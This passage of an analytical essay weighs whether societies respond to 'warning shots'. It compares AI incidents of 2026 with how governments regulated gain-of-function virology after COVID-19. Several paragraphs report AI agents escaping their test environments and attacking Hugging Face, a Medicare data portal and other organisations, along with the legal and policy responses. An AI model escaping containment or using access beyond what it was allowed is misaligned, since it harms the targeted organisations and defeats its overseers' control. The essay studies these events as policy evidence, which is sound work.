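All of this assumes that people will recognise a warning shot. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the essayist Gwern objects that "warning shot" is a conclusion people draw about an incident, not something they observe. His example is Sydney, the personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. It could not carry out the threats, so people found them funny and Microsoft treated them as a bug to patch. In Gwern's view, a system too weak to do harm will usually look incompetent or even adorable, and each harmless incident makes the next one seem more normal.

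Gwern was writing about near misses, in which nothing bad happens. An accident that killed people would be harder to dismiss. Martin found near misses encouraging, because he saw the many involving nuclear weapons as a sign that people tend to stop a disaster at the last moment. Gwern notes that others use the same history to argue that there was never much danger.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. Hundreds of agents took part, and OpenAI said it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later.

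OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" to the world (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, rejected talk of "rogue" AI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. Both sides treat the incident as serious, which did not happen with Sydney, but they disagree about what it was a warning of, much as Gwern would expect. A court order may be enough if the problem is one careless company, but a problem with AI in general calls for wider regulation or research.

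The weeks before the attack on Hugging Face resemble the ignored alarms in Martin's scenario. Sabin found in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Revell reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July.

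Australia announced broader measures after a separate incident. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government did not hear about it until September. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament, as White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. On 10 November, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government announced plans for:

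- a dedicated AI safety regulator with the power to enforce "significant penalties";
- mandatory safety and security rules, including independent checks of models and rapid notification of cybersecurity incidents;
- changes to criminal law, with a possible offence of failing to prevent an AI model from causing harm.

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and said it had begun implementing them. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) had reported in September that new AI laws would start in 2027.

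Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable" while describing its direct implications as minor. The response was fairly strong for the harm done, and it came within about two months of the government learning of the breach, roughly the time Shah thought most institutions needed in 2020. The longer delay was the three months before OpenAI told anyone in Canberra. A government cannot react to an incident that only the developer knows about, whereas people in 2020 could react to last week's cases. Australia's planned notification rule deals with this problem directly.

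None of these steps is comparable to a lockdown. California wants a court to impose safeguards and penalties, and Australia plans to supervise developers, but neither has proposed stopping the development of more powerful systems. Martin expected a drastic reaction only when disaster looked close, and a breach with minor effects did not make it look close, so the incidents of 2026 have not tested the most important part of his claim.

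They are more informative about Kulveit's drawer. Bonta could sue within four months because he relied on California's existing laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The European Union had prepared a law specifically for AI, and its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October, after Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model attacked three organisations during tests. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. They could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. But the law exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during testing, so legal experts doubt that it covers these incidents. The Commission may find that it prepared for a somewhat different emergency,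 as the British government found with its influenza plan in 2020.

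## Gain-of-function research as a test of learning from disaster

Krakovna raised the virus's possible laboratory origin only in her later review, as one unheeded warning among several. Others made it their main test of whether governments learn from disasters, focusing on gain-of-function research. Virologists use the term for a wide range of work on pathogens, much of it low-risk, but the disputed experiments make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly.

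Two papers made such experiments notorious in 2012. As The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* recounts, two teams with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it has killed around half of those known to have caught it. Supporters said the work would show which viruses to watch and help with vaccines. Critics feared that an accident could start the kind of pandemic the researchers wanted to prevent.

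The Wuhan Institute of Virology, which had used NIH money to study coronaviruses, is only miles from the market linked to many of the first reported COVID-19 cases. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, experts disagree about whether any of the institute's experiments counted as gain-of-function research. Most scientists still think the virus probably jumped from animals to people, but several US agencies, including the CIA, favour a laboratory leak, with low or moderate confidence.

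Gain-of-function research can serve as a test even if we never learn whether risky research caused the pandemic. If there is a 10% chance that it did, the expected toll is 2.2 million deaths, based on WHO's estimate of 22.1 million excess deaths. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who advised the US government on the 2012 papers, thinks perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the riskiest work, so stopping it would affect few people. Many virologists reply that the work has real benefits and that broad rules also delay harmless studies.

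### Yudkowsky and Ngo on what the pandemic showed

In a 2021 conversation, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued about the lesson of the pandemic. Yudkowsky expected governments to prepare for general AI about as well as they had prepared for the 2007 mortgage crisis before any mortgages defaulted. He put the chance above 50% that a given government, such as the American or British one, would do no better. If governments did react, he expected them to do the wrong thing in some unpredictable way. His example was the FDA, which stopped hospitals from using their own COVID-19 tests while the official tests were giving wrong results.

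Ngo suggested that one could also conclude that governments will restrict new technologies at enormous expense to avoid even a small risk of great harm. Yudkowsky found this absurdly optimistic. He said that if it were true, there would have been a globally coordinated ban on gain-of-function research. Ngo answered that he was only pointing out that Yudkowsky had chosen the pessimistic interpretation, not making a forecast. He asked what could have led anyone to predict such severe lockdowns, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had not predicted them.

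Ngo later explained that he saw strong opposition to new technology in general, including nuclear power, vaccines and genetic engineering, but did not think opponents chose their targets rationally. If they did, gain-of-function research would have been near the top of their list. This answers Yudkowsky's objection but makes Ngo's view hard to test, because almost any pattern of bans would fit it. The view also offers limited comfort about AI, since a government that dislikes new technology might restrict useful medical software and leave the most dangerous systems alone.

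### Soares's argument from the easier case

Nate Soares (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, turned the missing ban into a general argument. Soares, who then led MIRI, had advised people in early 2021 to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI. His argument in October 2022 ran as follows:

1. COVID-19 killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, so governments had received a very strong warning about pandemics.
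2. A ban on gain-of-function research has few economic interests against it. Governments often fund the laboratories, and Soares thought the main support came from about half a dozen researchers who found the work interesting and possibly helpful.
3. AI has enormous economic interests behind it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.
4. Despite "valiant effort", governments were nowhere near a global ban, and the US government was still funding the research.
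5. Governments that fail at the easier task after a real pandemic will probably fail at the harder one after an AI warning shot.

Soares considered two reasons for hope. The first was that sensible advisers would be more senior by the next crisis. He had some sympathy for this, but asked why they would be so much more influential in 2041 than in 2021. The second was that AI might need only modest help from governments. The commenter LawrenceC defended a version of this, noting that the United States already spends heavily on computing and imposes sanctions on China, so AI policy might need only more of what governments already do. Another commenter replied that these policies could help the United States build a dangerous system first.

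### Whether failing an easy task predicts failing a hard one

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, replied that COVID-19 is a single example and that governments are large and inconsistent, so they can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. He thought this left perhaps a 10% chance that governments would behave sanely on AI, and he asked for examples of governments handling something harder than COVID-19 well.

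He suggested Y2K himself. Many computers stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies repaired them before the flaw hurt anyone, a stronger response than they made to the threat of pandemics. But the deadline was certain, programmers knew how to fix the problem, and nobody had to give up anything valuable.

The ban on CFCs, the refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer, required companies to give up a profitable product, but they could replace it with equally effective alternatives. AI companies have no comparable substitute to sell. Another commenter recalled that research by Anders Sandberg had found things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them, and had put CFCs, chemical weapons and human cloning in this group.

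LawrenceC's best example, given in reply to Kokotajlo, is nuclear non-proliferation. As the commenter Mau pointed out, governments want nuclear weapons far more than they want gain-of-function research, yet the weapons have spread very slowly, so Soares's inference does not always hold. LawrenceC replied that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread and had power over the smaller states they protected. Yudkowsky has noted that uranium and centrifuges are hard to obtain, and that a bomb does not produce more and more wealth until it unpredictably destroys the world. Mau thought an obvious AI disaster might give the United States and China a similar shared interest in restraint. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through a few countries, so a small group of governments could also have much of the leverage that the superpowers had.

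The inference still has some force, because failure at a task that looks easy is evidence about harder ones, as a commenter called Vaniver argued. Mau accepted this but thought it was far from enough to show that policy would probably fail. Mau seems right, for the same reason that one failure changed the estimates only moderately in the earlier calculation.

A defender of Soares on the Effective Altruism Forum thought these examples missed the point. Soares expected AI to require a better response than any government had ever managed, so matching the response to Y2K would not be enough. COVID-19 mattered because it was probably the last good chance to see whether outside advisers could improve a government that much. On this reading, most of the pessimism comes from a prior belief about how difficult AI is, which the pandemic can't confirm.

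### Natural and man-made disasters

The LessWrong user lc (2022) had already rejected the comparison with COVID-19 that June, in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*. When people die of a natural disease, lc argued, the only people to blame are officials who made dull institutional mistakes, whereas a man-made disaster gives the public, politicians and journalists an industry to punish.

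The example was the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Nobody could show that it had killed anyone, but activists then won regulations so strict that, in lc's view, new American plants became uneconomical. If a large technology company's AI killed millions of people, lc expected a near shutdown of AI research, along with many counterproductive measures like those that followed the 11 September attacks.

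Commenters pointed out other differences between the two cases. The United States could prevent meltdowns at home without anyone else's help, and the anti-nuclear movement was much larger than any lobby for pandemic preparedness. Regulation stopped civilian plants but left the military use of nuclear power largely alone. One commenter agreed that a large AI disaster would bring strong regulation, but thought a small one was more likely and would bring much less.

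Another objection was that COVID-19 may be man-made. If so, lc's theory seems to predict a backlash against virologists, which had not happened by 2022. But blame requires people to agree on the cause. The commenter Donald Hobson imagined a nuclear explosion that some experts attribute to an AI system and others to terrorists, human hackers or badly secured weapons. By the time the evidence favours the AI explanation, the explosion is no longer news. AI accidents could easily be this confusing, so the objection limits lc's prediction to disasters with an obvious culprit.

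The same uncertainty gives governments a possible excuse in Soares's test. One commenter argued that officials who believed the virus had come from animals had no reason to ban laboratory work. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at MIRI, answered that governments had also neglected investment in vaccines, which protect against natural viruses too. He added that a possible laboratory leak is only a small step from a certain one, much smaller than the step from an accident with a weak AI system to the danger of a misaligned superintelligence. His point about vaccines is stronger because it holds wherever the virus came from.

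American laboratory accidents in 2014 are better evidence than the pandemic that societies learn from disaster. Dozens of government laboratory workers may have been exposed to anthrax, staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in an unsecured NIH storeroom, and a federal agency accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus. It was clear who was responsible, and the Obama administration paused new funding for some gain-of-function studies within months, even though no one had died.

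### Companies and probabilities

Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah both thought Soares was focused on the wrong audience. Hubinger hoped a warning shot would change the behaviour of AI companies that already took the risk seriously, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Shah expected it to bring more work on alignment and make it easier to persuade companies to adopt particular techniques. Soares's evidence is about governments, so it is of little use in judging whether a warning shot would have these effects. But OpenAI's missed warnings in 2026 show that even a company familiar with the risk can fail to respond.

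Thomas Larsen, an alignment researcher, put numbers on the company route. He gave a warning shot less than a 10% chance of happening. If one did happen, he gave an 80% chance that civilisation would put more resources into alignment and be more cautious about making AI more capable. He then gave a 70% chance that this would be enough to build and deploy an aligned general AI in time. Together these give

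0.8 × 0.7 = 56% after a warning shot, and at most 0.1 × 0.56 = 5.6% overall.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, asked how likely warning shots were to change the outcome from doom to a flourishing future in a world that would otherwise be doomed. He estimated a 75% chance of at least one warning shot, a 50% chance that people working on alignment would have a good plan for it, a 35% chance that they would have enough influence to carry the plan out, and a 5% chance that the plan would then change the outcome:

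0.75 × 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.05 ≈ 0.66%.

Lifland's total counts only worlds that a warning shot saves, while Larsen's can include worlds where alignment would have succeeded anyway, so Larsen's overstates the difference a warning shot makes. Lifland also defined a warning shot more loosely, as any event frightening enough for a prepared group to use, even if it did not closely resemble the danger the group feared most. That helps explain why he thought one so much more likely than Larsen did.

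If the incidents of 2026 meet Lifland's definition, his first factor becomes 100%, but his total rises only to about 0.88%. Most of his pessimism is in the last factor, which he called a quick gut-level guess. Larsen was also unsure of his figures. Another commenter doubted Larsen's count of about 30 alignment researchers at OpenAI and offered to bet against his 80%. Larsen largely agreed with Soares about governments, so even the more hopeful estimate doesn't rely on them.

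### How much people had tried

Several people on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned Soares's "valiant effort" and asked which campaigns had failed, but nobody produced much of a list. LawrenceC had noticed far more interest in AI policy than in biological risk at the movement's conferences, and even the biological specialists mostly worked on other things. If hardly anyone had campaigned for a ban, its absence is weak evidence about whether governments would listen. Vaniver thought the lack of campaigning would still be discouraging, because if even such an obviously good policy was not worth trying for, policy probably could not deliver what was needed in the much harder case of AI.

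The best-documented effort was a proposal for $30 billion in pandemic preparedness funding, which was originally part of President Biden's Build Back Better plan but had been dropped by the time the plan became the Inflation Reduction Act. A commenter with knowledge of the effort blamed a lack of grassroots support, saying the lobby had enough contacts in the administration to get the money proposed but not enough power to protect it from competing interests. Another commenter noted that Congress had still approved some smaller sums. Dropping the $30 billion was a clear failure to prepare after a disaster, regardless of where the virus came from.

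A commenter from Britain had the opposite experience to Soares and thought that influencing policy was easy, effective and neglected. One person's impression is weak evidence, but it suggests that Soares was generalising from American politics. Someone else with policy experience said that campaigners normally expect major reforms to take six to ten years and to fail several times first, whereas Soares had judged the result less than three years after the pandemic began.

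### What governments had done by late 2026

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 2014 | The United States pauses new federal funding for gain-of-function studies on influenza and some coronaviruses |
| 2017 | It lifts the pause and has a health department committee review risky proposals |
| May 2024 | The Biden administration announces a stricter review policy |
| 5 May 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order on the safety and security of biological research |
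| 20 May 2025 | The World Health Assembly adopts the Pandemic Agreement |
| 20 July 2026 | The US government issues a policy that prohibits federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research |

The first restriction weakened over time. The committee that replaced the pause examined only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged, according to the magazine Reason (2025). Its reviews could also be very slow. Undark describes a team that applied for funding in February 2022 and was rejected in July 2024, partly because the delay had made the results less useful.

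The executive order had effects before the permanent rules were ready. NIH's *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (June 2025) explained to researchers how the agency would apply the order. According to the University of Maine's explanation to its staff, NIH would end support for dangerous gain-of-function projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest.

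The permanent policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), covers work with any biological agent if the work could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes. These include making the agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct pathogen. An independent board must review borderline projects. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

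The policy also bars federal funding for mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes made from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. In theory, these organisms could threaten all life on Earth. The government restricted this technology before it had hurt anyone, which is consistent with Ngo's reading. But the decision also fits Sandberg's rule, because hardly anyone has a financial interest in making these organisms.

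Soares's fourth step is therefore out of date for the United States, where the government has stopped funding the research he complained about, and more thoroughly than it did in 2014. His claim about global bans still holds. The policy applies mainly to federally funded work and states that stopping all such research by American organisations would require further legislation. Institutions that receive no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. Purely computational design of new agents remains legal and eligible for federal funding, unless it involves a country or organisation of concern.

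Progress between countries has been slower. The Pandemic Agreement is legally binding, according to WHO, but countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and treatments developed from them. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that negotiators were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential in September 2026. In November they reaffirmed a target of May 2027 for finalizing the annex, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Even with the annex finished, the agreement would not ban gain-of-function research.

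The delay matters more for AI than for virology. Trump's order came more than five years after WHO called the outbreak a pandemic. The administration missed its own 2025 deadlines and published the policy 14 months after the order. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave agencies 120 more days, until mid-November 2026, to issue detailed guidance, and kept the suspended projects on hold in the meantime. Five years is normal for a major reform, but it is longer than the four years in which world output doubles in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff.

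Politics also played a large part in the decision. The New Atlantis notes that Americans' views on the origin of the virus had split along party lines, and that Trump's election sidelined the virologists who had defended the research. People who blamed a laboratory gained power and restricted laboratories, although the evidence about the origin remained disputed. This supports lc's claim that blame drives regulation, but it also suggests that governments may not weigh the evidence or choose the right target.

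Experts disagree about whether the policy targets the right research. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It also reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long campaigned for tighter rules, thought the policy could be too lax or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy's broad definitions would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

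This weakens Soares's premise more than his conclusion. He can no longer say that governments did approximately nothing about gain-of-function research after a pandemic. But this research was easier to restrict than AI would be, so success here is weaker evidence about AI than failure would have been. The field was small and depended heavily on public money, so the United States could impose much of the restriction by withdrawing grants. The leading AI companies raise their money from investors and customers, and a government that wanted to stop them would have to use other powers.
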